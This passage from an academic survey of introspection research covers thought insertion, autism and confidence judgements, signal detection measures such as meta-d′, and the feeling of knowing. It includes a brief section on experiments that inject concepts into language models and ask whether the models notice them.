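|---|---|---|
| Two separate systems (Nichols and Stich) | Unimpaired | Unaffected |
| Self-detection first, with mindreading built on it (Goldman) | Unimpaired | Worse |
| One system for both (Carruthers) | Impaired | Worse |

The predictions don't clearly separate the theories. On Carruthers's theory, the mindreading system has some inputs, such as inner speech and mental images, only when a person interprets her own mind. If an illness cut off those inputs, she might know herself badly and others well, even though she never had a separate detector for her own thoughts. And if both abilities failed together, an illness might have damaged two separate systems at once.

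### Thoughts that seem to come from someone else

Nichols and Stich believed that psychiatrists had already met patients with broken detectors. Some people with schizophrenia have "passivity experiences", in which another person seems to control their movements, take away their thoughts or put thoughts into their minds (thought insertion). In a case that the psychiatrist C. S. Mellor published in 1970, a woman looked out of her window and thought that the garden looked nice, but then had thoughts that she said belonged to the television presenter Eamonn Andrews. She said that he treated her mind "like a screen" and flashed his thoughts onto it like pictures.

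The British neuropsychologist Chris Frith proposed an explanation that fits Nichols and Stich's claim. It starts with movement and relies on the efference copy, a copy of the brain's command that also seems to be involved in inner speech. When a woman lifts a cup, a monitor in her brain receives the copy and compares the actual movement with the predicted one. If they match, the movement feels like her own. If the copy never arrives, her arm still lifts the cup as she intended, but something else seems to have moved it.

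Frith suggested in 1992 that thinking works in a similar way. Normally the monitor registers that a person is about to think something. If it fails, the thought is unexpected and seems to come from outside.

The evidence for the first half of this account is fairly good. In 1989 Frith and John Done had patients play a video game with a joystick. Those with passivity experiences could correct their mistakes when they saw the results on the screen, but were much worse than other patients at doing so when they had to rely on knowing what they had just done. People also find a touch less tickly when they produce it themselves. In 2000 Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and colleagues found that patients with passivity experiences or hallucinated voices felt no such difference.

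Both experiments are about movement, and it is less clear that thinking involves commands a monitor could copy. A woman can intend to lift a cup before she lifts it, but she can't intend to think that the grass looks cool without already having that thought in mind. Most thoughts also arrive unplanned, as when a tune or a forgotten errand pops into someone's head, and people don't usually conclude that a television presenter sent them. So a missing signal can't be the whole explanation. Something must also lead the patient to accept such an unlikely source for the thought.

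Even if Frith is right, his monitor is not the one Nichols and Stich need, which tells a person what she is thinking. Mellor's patient knew what she was thinking, since she could report the inserted thoughts and distinguish them from her own thought about the garden. But she lacked the sense of having produced the inserted thoughts. Nichols and Stich could say that her mechanism copied the thought but left off the words "I think", though they would then have to explain why it did this for some thoughts and not others.

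Their claim also requires these patients to be good at mindreading. Some early evidence suggested that patients with passivity experiences are good at it, but most studies have found that people with schizophrenia in general do worse than others on mindreading tests. That is closer to what Carruthers would expect.

### Whether the patient mistakes whose thought it is

Thought insertion also seems to provide a counterexample to Sydney Shoemaker's claim that a man who feels bored can't be right that somebody is bored but wrong that it is him. Philosophers call this "immunity to error through misidentification." Mellor's patient knew that someone was thinking a certain thought, but she was wrong about who it was. The philosopher John Campbell made a similar argument in 1999.

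One reply is that the patient was right that the thoughts occurred in her mind and wrong only about who authored them. She said that they appeared in *her* mind, which she compared to a screen. G. Lynn Stephens and George Graham use such remarks to distinguish whose mind a thought occurs in from who authored it. If Shoemaker's claim is only about whose mind a thought occurs in, the patient's case doesn't count against it. Kriegel could say the same, since he holds that introspection presents its objects as occurring "in me", and the patient was right about that.

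Another reply is that Shoemaker's claim covers judgements in which a person ascribes a state to herself, whereas the patient ascribed her own thought to somebody else. To refute Shoemaker, she would have had to notice Eamonn Andrews's thought and take it for her own, and ordinary patients can't do that because they have no access to his thoughts.

This second reply saves the claim, but it also means that thought insertion can't test it. A test would need two people whose brains were wired together so that one person's detector responded to the other's boredom. An inner sense theorist can say that the first person would feel bored and be wrong about whose boredom it was. On that view, people are safe from the error only because each detector happens to be connected to one brain. Shoemaker thought the safety didn't depend just on how brains are connected. Patients can't settle the disagreement,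 because nobody's brain is wired to another person's in this way.

### Damage that nobody would notice

People with broken detectors may exist without anyone having noticed. In *A Difficulty for Testing the Inner Sense Theory of Introspection*, Roche argues that such people would seem normal to themselves and to others as long as their mindreading still worked.

Roche is partly answering an argument by Mark Engelbert and Carruthers. They point out that an inner sense would need a separate mechanism, or at least a separate channel, for each type of mental state. Damage to one channel should then leave someone able to report her beliefs but not her desires, or what she sees but not what she hears. Such people don't seem to exist, so Engelbert and Carruthers conclude that there is no inner sense.

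This follows only if a person with a damaged channel has no other way to learn about her desires. Nichols, Stich and Goldman all accept that people sometimes interpret themselves, and Roche thinks confabulation proves it. His main example is a 1999 experiment by Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley. Two people wearing headphones moved a cursor together over a screen full of pictured objects. One secretly worked for the experimenters and sometimes forced the cursor to stop on a particular object. The other heard the name of that object at around the same time.

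The real participants tended to say that they had intended the stop. They claimed a stronger intention when they heard the word closer to the stop, and none when it came a second afterward. When nobody forced the cursor, hearing a word had no detectable effect on where it stopped, so the words don't seem to have given them real intentions. They apparently inferred an intention from the timing, which was reasonable. Critics have questioned the experiment's methods, but Roche needs only the conclusion that people *can* interpret themselves, and he has several other studies to draw on.

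He thinks the method behind these mistakes is simply mindreading, applied to oneself. It would be a good substitute for a broken detector:

- It would cover every type of mental state that the person can recognise in others, so she would not lose the ability to report desires.
- It would usually be right, because experimenters have to set up unusual situations to make it fail.
- Her extra mistakes would tend to escape notice, since people rarely contradict someone about her own mind. Some mistakes would even correct themselves. If a man wrongly says that he intends to go to a wedding, he may form the intention because he has said so.
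- It would not feel like guesswork. Split-brain patients who invent reasons for what they have done seem to find those reasons as obvious as anyone else does, even just after an experimenter has reminded them of their condition.

This argument weakens both sides' evidence. Engelbert and Carruthers can't infer much from the absence of people who have lost touch with their desires. Nichols and Stich can't easily use schizophrenia either, because a broken detector with a good substitute should have subtle effects, and a symptom such as believing that a television presenter is thinking in your head isn't subtle.

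Roche's defence creates a problem for inner sense theory because it revives the question, raised by Shoemaker's example of self-blind George, of why people would have evolved a detector. The damage might also be detectable, as colour blindness is. The right test would involve thoughts that leave no clues, such as Abigail's wordless wondering about the truck and the car. A person whose detector had failed should be bad at reporting these, but nobody else would know what the person had been thinking, so nobody could check the answers.

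### Planting a state and asking about it

Researchers can plant a known state in a large language model, the type of system behind chatbots. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded the internal activity that goes with a concept, added it to a model's processing, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Two 2025 versions of Anthropic's Claude detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time under the best conditions.

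Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested 821 concepts on two other models. Depending on where they added the activity, one model reported an injection in up to 54 per cent of its coherent answers and the other in up to 32 per cent. Neither reported an injection when there was none. Noticing a change seems to be a separate ability from identifying it, because the models named the right concept in at most 14 and 13 per cent of answers respectively, and three quarters of the first model's wrong guesses were "apple".

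Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether even noticing an injected concept depends on monitoring an internal state. In some trials they injected nothing and instead told the model in writing that it was obsessed with the concept. Models that had passed the original test often reported an injection in these trials too, and they couldn't reliably tell the two cases apart when given the choice. The models may have been responding to anything unusual. So even when experimenters know which state is present, a correct "yes" is weak evidence that the model detects that state, unless they also include trials that are equally strange for some other reason.

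### Autism and doing two things at once

Self-interpretation could hide a broken detector, but it relies on mindreading, so people who read others badly should also interpret themselves badly. If they still know their own minds well, they must be using something other than mindreading. This makes autism a better test than schizophrenia.

Nichols and Stich claimed that autistic people know their own minds well. They relied partly on a 1994 study in which Hurlburt, Francesca Happé and Uta Frith gave beepers to three adults with Asperger's syndrome, a diagnosis that psychiatrists now include under autism. All three could describe their experience at the moment of the beep, mostly as visual images. But the sample was very small, and the researchers had no independent way to check the descriptions.

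Nicholson, Carruthers and colleagues gave a task with right and wrong answers to 25 autistic children and teenagers and 25 others of similar age and IQ. On each of 60 trials, a child chose the lighter of two blue patches or the more densely speckled of two patterns, then answered the question "Are you confident?" A "yes" won 30 points if the choice was right and lost 30 if it was wrong, while a "no" won or lost 10. In another version with the same stakes, the child clicked on a triangle or a circle to place a large or small bet, and nobody mentioned confidence.

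The researchers measured how well each child's confidence separated right choices from wrong ones, and divided this by how well the child could tell the patches apart. A score of about 1 means a person's confidence reflects all the information behind the choice. When asked how confident they were, the autistic group averaged 0.51 and the other group 1.45 (p = 0.01). With bets, the autistic group scored 1.04 and the other group 0.60, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.45).

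The researchers suggest that a child can bet well without thinking about her own mind, because an easy choice feels good and that feeling makes a risky bet attractive. Macaques can also learn to bet this way, which some psychologists have taken as evidence that monkeys monitor their own uncertainty. If children can bet well without self-awareness, perhaps monkeys can too, and Goldman's view that self-awareness comes first would lose some support.

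Autism might affect mindreading and self-awareness separately, so the researchers also tried to interfere with mindreading in other people. They gave the same tasks to four groups of 40 students. Half of the students also had to listen to short phrases through headphones, such as "That's not what I was told", and say whether the speaker sounded, for example, uneasy or provoked. This extra task lowered the average confidence score from 1.52 to 0.02 (p = 0.01), but had no clear effect on betting (p = 0.28).

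To test whether any distraction would have the same effect, the researchers had 62 more people say whether the speaker was male or female. Half heard the original phrases, and half heard sentences with the words in reverse order, spoken in a flat voice. Neither task significantly lowered the confidence score compared with doing no second task.

The averages are unstable, so they support Carruthers less strongly than they seem to. A score of 0.02 would mean that students' confidence was almost unrelated to whether they were right, but the standard deviation in that group was about 4, so a few extreme scores could have pulled the average down. Before the researchers divided by performance, the measure had fallen only from 1.76 to 1.13. It was 1.14 in the first control task, where people judged whether the original speakers were male or female. On this simpler measure, confidence judgements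 were just as poor in that task as in the mindreading task, although all the groups were about equally good at telling the patches apart.

Perhaps those people couldn't help noticing the speakers' emotions. The researchers added the reversed sentences because of this possibility, and with them the simpler measure was 1.43. But the researchers acknowledge that naming an emotion may just take more attention or memory than saying "male" or "female". A control task that was equally hard but had nothing to do with minds would be more convincing.

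### Later evidence on autism

The finding about autistic children is better supported than a general claim about autistic people. Carpenter and Williams (2022), in *A meta-analysis and critical review of metacognitive accuracy in autism*, combined 17 studies of 412 autistic and 453 non-autistic people. On average, the autistic groups judged their own performance less accurately, by 0.47 standard deviations. The gap was 0.59 in children and 0.27 in adults, and the adult figure was compatible with no difference.

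The gap also depended on the question. It was 0.45 for confidence in an answer already given, but almost exactly zero when people predicted whether they would remember something they had just studied. One general system for understanding minds should presumably affect both judgements, so Carruthers would need to explain why the second shows almost no gap. One possible explanation is that people can predict what they will remember from simple cues, such as how easy a word seems, without thinking much about their own minds.

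Studies of autistic adults have had mixed results. *Relationships between implicit and explicit uncertainty monitoring and mindreading* (Nicholson, Williams and colleagues, 2019) found that autistic adults judged their confidence less accurately than others, but were just as good at opting out of difficult trials. *Putting Your Money Where Your Mouth is* (Carpenter, Williams and Nicholson, 2019) found that autistic adults bet on their own answers as accurately as others but took longer to do it. The extra time may mean that they use a more laborious process, in which case equal accuracy would not show that the usual process is intact.

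Another study, *Facing up to others' emotions*, compared 63 autistic adults with 67 non-autistic adults who had to recognise emotions in faces. It found no evidence that the autistic adults were worse at telling when their answers were right. This fits poorly with the one-system view, because the task required mindreading.

Fazioli, Hadad and colleagues (2026) report a still more awkward result in *Perceptual meta-uncertainty reveals enhanced calibration of sensory confidence in autism*. In each of three experiments, about 30 autistic and just over 40 other people sorted tilted striped patches into two categories and rated their confidence. The researchers used a mathematical model to estimate how much random error affected each person's sense of their own uncertainty. The autistic group had less of this error when a good decision depended only on how clearly people could see the patch. It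 had no such advantage when people also had to consider how common each category was, or how many points it earned. Weise (2025), in *Metacognition and Cognitive Flexibility in Autistic and Neurotypically-Developing Populations*, likewise reports that autistic people may judge their own performance on visual and spatial tasks more accurately than others do.

So weak mindreading doesn't always come with poor self-judgement. That counts against the simplest version of the one-system view, but it supports Nichols and Stich less than it might seem to. Someone can judge from how easy a choice felt that she probably picked the right patch, without detecting any belief or desire. Nichols and Stich proposed their Monitoring Mechanism to explain how she knows what she believes, not how she judges the belief's likelihood of being true.

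A 2010 study by David Williams and Happé came closer to testing awareness of an attitude. They tapped children below the knee to make the leg jerk, then asked whether the child had meant to move it. Autistic children were less likely than comparable non-autistic children to recognise that they hadn't, and those who got this wrong also tended to do badly on tests of understanding false beliefs. A working detector of intentions should have found none. The result favours Carruthers's view, unless the autistic children knew what had happened and had trouble only with the phrase "meant to".

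## Judging how likely one is to be right

When Williams and Happé tapped the children's knees, they could mark the answers right or wrong because they knew that no child had meant to kick. Researchers can rarely check reports about the mind this way, but confidence is an exception. If a man says he is fairly sure that the second of two tones was louder, the experimenter knows whether he is right. After a few hundred answers, she can work out how closely his confidence follows his accuracy. Sackur counts the study of these judgments among the most successful work on introspection.

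When a participant says "I'm fairly sure," he describes how he feels about his answer and also implies that the answer is probably right. The experimenter can score only the second part. A participant who feels sure but is wrong may still have described his feeling perfectly. So these experiments measure how well people monitor their own performance, and only less directly how well they introspect.

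### Hits, false alarms and d′

The standard way to score confidence comes from signal detection theory, which engineers developed to evaluate radar and psychologists adopted in the 1950s. In a hearing test with 200 trials, for example, the machine plays a faint tone on half the trials and nothing on the rest. The patient presses a button whenever she thinks she hears a tone. Pressing when there was a tone is a hit, and not pressing is a miss. Pressing when there was no tone is a false alarm, and not pressing is a correct rejection.

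The theory assumes that on every trial her hearing produces an internal response of some strength, rather than a simple yes or no. Even silence produces a response, because there is always random noise in the ear and brain. Over many trials, the strengths form one bell curve for silence and another, further up the scale, for the tone. The curves overlap, so silence sometimes produces a stronger response than a tone does. She can only set a criterion and press whenever the response exceeds it.

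Her sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the middles of the two curves:

> d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the proportion of tones she reports, and F is the proportion of silent trials on which she reports one. The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. About 84 per cent of a bell curve lies below the point one standard deviation above its middle, so z(0.84) is about 1 and, similarly, z(0.16) is about −1. If she reports 84 of the 100 tones and has 16 false alarms, her d′ is 1 − (−1), or about 2. Someone who couldn't hear the tones would have a d′ of 0.

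Suppose a man with equally good hearing is afraid of missing a tone, so he presses at the slightest hint of one. He reports 98 of the tones but also has 50 false alarms. He is right on 74 per cent of trials, compared with her 84 per cent, but his d′ is also about 2, since z(0.98) is about 2 and z(0.5) is 0. He differs from her only in his criterion. In *Introspection Is Signal Detection*, Morales gives the example of someone who walks past a dark alley after hearing that a robber is on the run. They may take a dim shape for a face when they would otherwise have dismissed it as a shadow.

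### From confidence to meta-d′

The theory accounts for confidence by adding more criteria. The patient is sure there was a tone when the response is far above her criterion, sure there wasn't when it is far below, and unsure when it is close.

Confidence can also be high or low overall without being more or less informative. A quiz player might say he is 99 per cent sure whenever he is right and 90 per cent sure whenever he is wrong. He would be badly overconfident, but a teammate who knew his habits could tell which of his answers were right.

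It is harder to compare how informative two people's confidence is, because this depends on how well they do the task. Someone with sharp hearing gets many responses that are far from her criterion, so her confidence will separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well even if she is no better than anyone else at monitoring herself. Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau devised a measure called meta-d′ to deal with this. The calculation works backwards:

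1. Calculate the patient's d′ from her answers.
2. Record how often she was confident when she was right, and how often when she was wrong.
3. Imagine an ideal listener whose confidence uses all the information behind each answer. Find the d′ that this listener would need in order to produce the patient's pattern of confidence. This is her meta-d′.
4. Divide her meta-d′ by her d′.

If her d′ is 2 and her meta-d′ is 1.4, the ratio is 0.7, and her confidence is only as informative as that of an ideal listener with worse hearing. On the usual interpretation, she has lost 30 per cent of the information between answering and judging her answer, and a ratio of 1 would mean she had lost none. The ratio can exceed 1 if she learns something after answering, such as that she pressed too soon. Nicholson and colleagues scored the autistic children's confidence using ratios of this kind.

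### Problems with the ratio

Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, compared 17 measures using six large data sets from perceptual experiments. To check that each one measured something real, he altered the confidence ratings on a few trials, lowering them by a point where people had been right and raising them by a point where they had been wrong. In one data set, altering 6 per cent of the trials reduced the average meta-d′ from 1.14 to 0.72. All the other measures fell too, so in this sense all 17 are valid.

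None of these measures is perfect. The five that make no correction for performance, including meta-d′ itself, rose by between 1.3 and 3 standard deviations when the task got easier. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ left a much smaller effect in the opposite direction (−0.18). Subtracting d′ instead, as some researchers have done, overcorrected much more (−0.58). The ratio also rose a little when Rahnev recoded the ratings to make people look more confident, so it doesn't fully separate how informative confidence is from how high it is.

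The most serious weakness appeared when he compared the same people's scores on different days. With 400 trials, the reliability of the ratio from one day to another was only 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement. With 50 trials it was 0.16. Average confidence was far more stable, with a reliability above 0.86. These figures come from a single data set of 70 people, but they suggest that someone's usual level of confidence is much easier to measure than how well she usually judges her own accuracy. Scores from odd and even trials in the same stretch of testing agreed closely, so some of the variation between days may be real change.

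A ratio below 1 also need not mean that any information was lost. If the patient's standard for calling herself "sure" shifts during the test, her ratings will look less informative even though she has all the information she needs. Mixing easy and hard trials raises the ratio. To know which has happened, we would need to know how people produce confidence, and there are many competing explanations. *How Do Humans Give Confidence?* (Shekhar and Rahnev, 2023) compared 14 of them.

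Rahnev still recommends the ratio as the default because no other measure is clearly better. He advises collecting at least 100 trials from each person, and ideally 400 to compare individuals. Nicholson and colleagues collected 60 from each child. They were comparing groups, which requires fewer trials, but an individual child's score from so few means little. The ratio also becomes unstable when d′ is close to 0, because d′ is its denominator. That could have produced some of the extreme scores among the students who had to listen to emotional voices.

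### The anterior prefrontal cortex

In 2010 Stephen Fleming, Rimona Weil and colleagues at University College London looked for differences in brain structure between people who are good and bad at judging their own accuracy. They showed 32 healthy people two brief displays of striped patches. One display contained a patch with stronger contrast than the rest, and participants said which display it was, then rated their confidence from 1 to 6. A computer kept adjusting the contrast so that everyone was right about 71 per cent of the time. Like dividing by d′, this prevented a person's confidence ratings from looking more informative just because that person saw the patches better.

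The researchers scored how well each person's confidence predicted their accuracy, from 0.5 (no guide at all) to 1 (a perfect guide). Scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.75. People with higher scores tended to have more grey matter in the right anterior prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead (peak t = 4.8, significant after correction for searching the whole brain). Grey matter there was not related to how well people saw the patches (r = 0.15) or how confident they were overall (r = −0.02). High scorers also showed differences in the nerve fibres that connect with this region.

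A correlation found by searching the whole brain for the strongest effect will usually look larger than it is, especially in a sample of only 32 people. The researchers acknowledged that the correlation doesn't show whether the anatomy produces the skill or practice at the skill changes the anatomy.

Several later studies also linked the volume of this region to confidence judgments. Allen, Glen and colleagues (2017), in *Metacognitive ability correlates with hippocampal and prefrontal microstructure*, point out that volume is a crude measure, because it depends on the scanner and may reflect many features of the tissue. They scanned 48 people with a method sensitive to myelin, the fatty sheath around nerve fibres, and looked first at the places earlier studies had identified. People whose confidence was more informative showed signs of more myelin in the right anterior prefrontal cortex.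 But the strongest effect was nearly three centimetres from the 2010 peak, beside a spot they had assigned to a neighbouring region, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. So their result supports a role for this part of the brain more than it confirms the original finding. They also found that better judges had signs of *less* myelin in the left hippocampus, which nobody had predicted.

Studies of brain damage give better evidence about causes. In 2014 Fleming and colleagues tested patients with damage to the anterior prefrontal cortex. The patients performed normally on a visual task, but according to Morales their confidence was only about half as efficient as other people's at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones. Studies that temporarily disrupt the prefrontal cortex with magnetic pulses have been less consistent. A 2010 study found that the pulses made people's reports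 of what they had seen less informative without affecting their performance on the task, but Daniel Bor and colleagues failed to reproduce this in 2017. Clinical studies of grey matter are also mixed. *Metacognitive sensitivity and symptoms of mental disorder*, a review, cites one study that linked poor confidence judgments to reduced grey matter volume in people with substance use disorder, and another that found no such link in psychosis.

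*The neurological implications of metacognition* (2026) describes a meta-analysis of 47 imaging studies that found activity in both the middle and the sides of the prefrontal cortex when people judged their own performance. This is fairly strong evidence that prefrontal regions help people judge their own decisions. It is much less certain whether the size of one region predicts how well a person does this. Brain structure hardly changes from day to day, but the ratio used to measure this ability does, so Rahnev thinks studies relating the two may need very large samples.

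### One monitor or several

If people had a single monitor that assessed all their thinking, someone who could tell when her eyes had misled her should also be able to tell when her memory had. Early studies disagreed about whether these two abilities are correlated. *Cross-Domain Association in Metacognitive Efficiency Depends on First-Order Task Types* (Lee, Ruby and colleagues, 2018) suggests that the format of the questions was partly responsible. One study that found a correlation asked people to choose between two options in both tasks. Another that found none used two options in one task and yes-or-no questions in the other.

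Most of the early studies also had too few participants to detect a modest correlation. In *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020) tested 181 young adults on four two-option tasks: remembering which words they had seen together, answering general knowledge questions, judging which of two circles contained more dots, and doing a short puzzle that involved adding up numbers mixed with letters. The ratios correlated between tasks in five of the six pairs, and the estimates for all six ranged from 0.28 to 0.69. The exception was word memory and dot judging, where the estimate was 0.28 but the plausible range ran from just below 0 to 0.60.

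Those figures depend heavily on the statistical method. Each task had only 40 trials, so the researchers used a model that makes each person's score less noisy by drawing on data from the whole group. When they calculated each person's ratio separately, the correlations fell to between 0.05 and 0.25, and only two of the six were significant. Their simulations suggest that the group model estimates the true correlations more accurately when there are few trials, but they had not originally planned to use it.

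Lund, Correa and colleagues (2025), in *Domain generality in metacognitive ability*, published their plan in advance. They tested vision, memory for recent events and general knowledge, and found that the tasks shared up to 15 to 20 per cent of the variation between people. The lowest correlation was between two sets of trivia questions, one on nutrition and the other on the world economy. If people had a single ability to monitor their general knowledge, these two should have correlated most strongly. Lund and colleagues suggest that people may start with different expectations about how much they know of each subject.

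*Metacognition in Decision-Making Across Domains and Modalities* reports a somewhat different result from ten tasks in three studies in Denmark and Poland, with between 253 and 547 participants. It found a weak general ability, plus one module for perceptual tasks and another for cognitive ones. *Intention offloading*, a smaller comparison, likewise found that the ratio correlated between two perceptual tasks but not between either of them and a memory task. However, the highest correlation Mazancieux and colleagues found was between general knowledge and judging dots, which belong to different modules on this account.

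The brain evidence also suggests a mixture. The patients with anterior prefrontal damage were bad at judging their own vision but judged their own memory normally. *Domain-General and Domain-Specific Patterns of Activity Supporting Metacognition in Human Prefrontal Cortex* found that some prefrontal activity was common to confidence in perception and in memory, and some was specific to one or the other.

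A share of 15 to 20 per cent amounts to a correlation of about 0.4, which is close to the correlation between the same person's ratios on different days. With a measure this unstable, we can't expect much higher correlations between tasks, even if the same monitor handles all of them. But people who do several tasks in one session may be alert or tired in all of them, which would produce a correlation without any lasting general ability. The large studies rule out completely separate monitors more convincingly than they show how much the tasks share.

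What they share may be skill at judging how difficult a question is, as Mazancieux and colleagues suggest. It need not be a device that inspects mental states. A person could tell from the question itself that it is hard, because two circles have nearly the same number of dots or an actor is obscure, and lower her confidence accordingly. Memory for arbitrary word pairs offers fewer such clues, which may be why it correlated least with judging dots.

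### The feeling of knowing

Psychologists began asking what people base such judgments on in the 1960s, when they studied the experience of failing to remember a name yet being sure that one knows it. In *The neural basis of metacognitive ability*, Fleming and Dolan (2012) suggest that judgments like this, made before one answers, may depend on the middle of the prefrontal cortex, while judgments about an answer already given depend more on its sides.

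In 1965 the psychologist Joseph Hart asked people general knowledge questions. When they couldn't answer one, he asked whether they felt they would recognise the answer, then gave them several options to choose from. They chose correctly more often when they had felt they would, so the feeling was a useful, though far from perfect, guide to what they knew but could not recall.

Hart thought that memory has a monitor that checks whether an answer is stored before the person searches for it. This would save people from searching at length for a phone number they never learned. Such a monitor would be very close to an inner sense, because it would detect the stored memory directly, even when the person couldn't retrieve it.

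Asher Koriat proposed in 1993 that no such monitor is needed. According to his accessibility theory, a person tries to retrieve the answer and notices how much comes to mind, and how easily. Someone trying to recall a name might think that it begins with B, has two syllables and sounds Scottish. The more of these fragments come to mind, the more strongly she feels she knows the name, but she has no separate way of checking whether they are correct.

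Koriat had people memorise strings of four letters. After a distracting task, they reported as many of the letters as they could and rated how likely they were to recognise the whole string. People who produced more letters gave higher ratings, whether the letters were right or wrong. The ratings still predicted recognition fairly well, because most of the letters people produced were right. So the feeling of knowing can be accurate without access to the missing answer, provided what comes to mind is usually correct.

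The theory also predicts when the feeling should mislead. When asked for the capital of Australia, many people immediately think of Sydney and recall a lot about it, so they should feel that they know the answer even if they have never heard of Canberra. Koriat later found that with deceptive questions like this, a strong feeling of knowing no longer predicted that someone would recognise the right answer.

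In 1992, Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter produced the feeling of knowing an answer when there was no answer in memory to detect. They showed people arithmetic problems such as 23 × 17, repeating some many times so that people gradually learned the answers. Each time, participants had less than a second to decide whether to recall the answer or work it out. The researchers then added problems with familiar numbers but a different operation, such as 23 + 17. Participants had never seen these problems, but they often chose to recall the answer, much as they did with practised problems, and their choice depended on how often they had seen the numbers.

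A monitor that read the memory itself should not have made this mistake, because there was no memory of the answer to read. It should not have responded to Koriat's wrong letters either. The results make more sense if people infer from cues that they know something, much as someone might infer from the lights next door that her neighbours are at home. The inference is usually right, but it can be wrong, for example if the lights are on a timer.

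Hart's monitor could still exist in a reduced form, because Reder and Ritter's experiment concerns a very quick decision, and people may check more carefully when they have longer. But Hart's own results don't require a monitor, since partial recall would explain them too.

Relying on cues still takes some self-monitoring, because the fragments that come to mind and the ease with which they come are themselves mental events, and something in the person has to respond to them. That response need not be a judgment. Ease could make her feel more confident without her ever thinking "that came easily", as a warm room can make her sleepy without her noticing the temperature. In this respect the cue-based account requires less than Carruthers's theory of self-interpretation, in which she has to apply concepts of mental states.

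Perception seems to involve similar shortcuts. Morales describes experiments in which people judge two sorts of image equally accurately but are more confident about one sort. Both have the same ratio of signal to noise, but the images that inspire more confidence have more contrast overall and so look more intense. People apparently treat the intensity as a sign that they are right. Beliefs can also affect confidence. *Are the Contributions of Processing Experience and Prior Beliefs to Confidence Ratings* considers confidence as a product of both a person's experience of doing a task and their prior beliefs. Someone convinced she is hopeless at geography might doubt an answer that came to her instantly.

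Feelings of knowing also affect how well people perform. Mazancieux and colleagues found, as others had, that people's confidence tracked their accuracy better in memory tasks than in visual ones. They suggest that a person who thinks she doesn't know an answer stops searching for it, and so is more likely to get it wrong. Her low confidence would then seem justified partly because it led her to stop searching.

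### Detecting an experience

These experiments all concern judgments about whether an answer is right. Morales proposes that people also use signal detection to introspect their experiences, such as pains, mental images and visual impressions. In the hearing test, a tone produces an internal response, and the patient decides whether that response is strong enough to count as a tone. On Morales's account, a pain produces an internal introspective response, and the person decides whether that response is strong enough to count as a pain.

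An experience has a certain intensity, which Morales calls its mental strength. Stronger experiences usually produce stronger introspective responses, although noise can disturb the connection. People should therefore be most accurate about strong experiences and make more mistakes about faint ones. Morales illustrates this with visits to the dentist:

- A man with a raging toothache says that he is in pain. The response is far above his criterion, so he is right and very confident.
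- An hour after he takes strong painkillers, a faint ache remains. The response falls just short of his criterion, and he says, wrongly and without much confidence, that the pain has gone.
- Another man has exactly the same faint ache but knows from experience that painkillers take hours to work fully. This lowers his criterion, so he correctly says that he is still in pain.
- A frightened patient under a powerful anaesthetic yelps and reports an intense pain before the dentist has touched her. Morales counts this as a false alarm.

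This is a detection theory in the tradition of Armstrong's self-scanning brain, but it gives a fuller account of when the detector will fail. Morales thinks that philosophers who call introspection infallible have relied on a narrow range of examples, such as severe pains and bright colours, for which the theory predicts very few mistakes. The theory also suggests that Shoemaker's claim that a rational person in a given mental state will normally believe she is in it should mention intensity, since the claim may be true of agony but false of a slight ache. Morales adds that the patients with prefrontal damage had a condition somewhat like self-blindness, since they saw normally but had trouble assessing what they saw.

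That last step depends on confidence being a good substitute for introspection. Morales grants that the two differ in principle but cites evidence that people give almost identical results whether they rate their confidence or the visibility of what they saw. The substitution is reasonable for faint images on a screen but less so for general knowledge, where someone can be certain that Paris is in France without any vivid experience.

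The larger difficulty is that nobody can score introspective reports as right or wrong. The audiologist knows when the machine played a tone, so she can count hits and false alarms and calculate d′, but the dentist has no independent record of when the patient was in pain. Damage to the tooth is a poor guide because, as Morales himself notes, people can feel intense pain in a missing limb and little or none from a serious injury when their adrenaline is high. So the frightened patient may really have been in pain, caused by fear instead of the drill, and her report would then be a hit. Mckilliam writes in *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science* that many people think such errors are difficult or even impossible to detect.

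Even if we agree that she made a mistake, the theory can explain it in two ways. Fear and the vibration of the instruments may have strengthened her introspective response, or fear may have lowered her criterion. In a hearing test, we could tell which had happened from the hits and false alarms. Without them, the theory can accommodate almost any report after the fact. Morales says that it currently uses the insights of signal detection theory and not its strict mathematics. That is fair, but signal detection theory is testable because of its mathematics.

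A strong pain is easy to detect, but it may still be hard to say whether it is burning or stabbing. In signal detection theory, how well someone can tell two signals apart depends on how different the signals are. Two dazzling lights of nearly the same colour, for example, are hard to distinguish. So the theory gives us no general reason to expect people to describe an intense experience accurately.

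Morales applies the theory only to sensory experiences, though he thinks it could extend to anything that has degrees of intensity, perhaps including thoughts and desires. In *The future of metacognition research*, Katyal and Fleming (2024) raise the related concern that confidence research's success with tasks that have right answers may have drawn attention away from feelings that have no obvious standard of correctness. Attitudes are even harder to fit into the theory. A craving can be more or less intense, but the belief that Lisbon is west of Madrid can be completely firm while nothing is going on in consciousness, and it is unclear what signal a detector would then pick up.

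## Reports of why one chose or judged as one did

Psychologists can often check what people say about the causes of their choices, though they can't easily check a report of pain. They change one thing, such as the order of goods on a table, and see whether people choose differently. Then they ask people what influenced them.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, used evidence of this kind to argue that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments and choices. Nisbett and Wilson think that people who explain why they did something are really judging which causes would be plausible. Few articles about introspection have been more influential. Johansson et al. (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, counted 2,633 citations of it by May 2006, over five times as many as for Thomas Nagel's classic essay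 "What is it like to be a bat?"

### Stockings, detergent and a swinging cord

In their best-known study, Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When interviewers asked directly whether position could have affected it, virtually everyone said no, usually with a worried glance that suggested they thought they had misheard or that the interviewer was mad. The researchers had found the effect by accident, after failing to influence people with the smell of the clothes.

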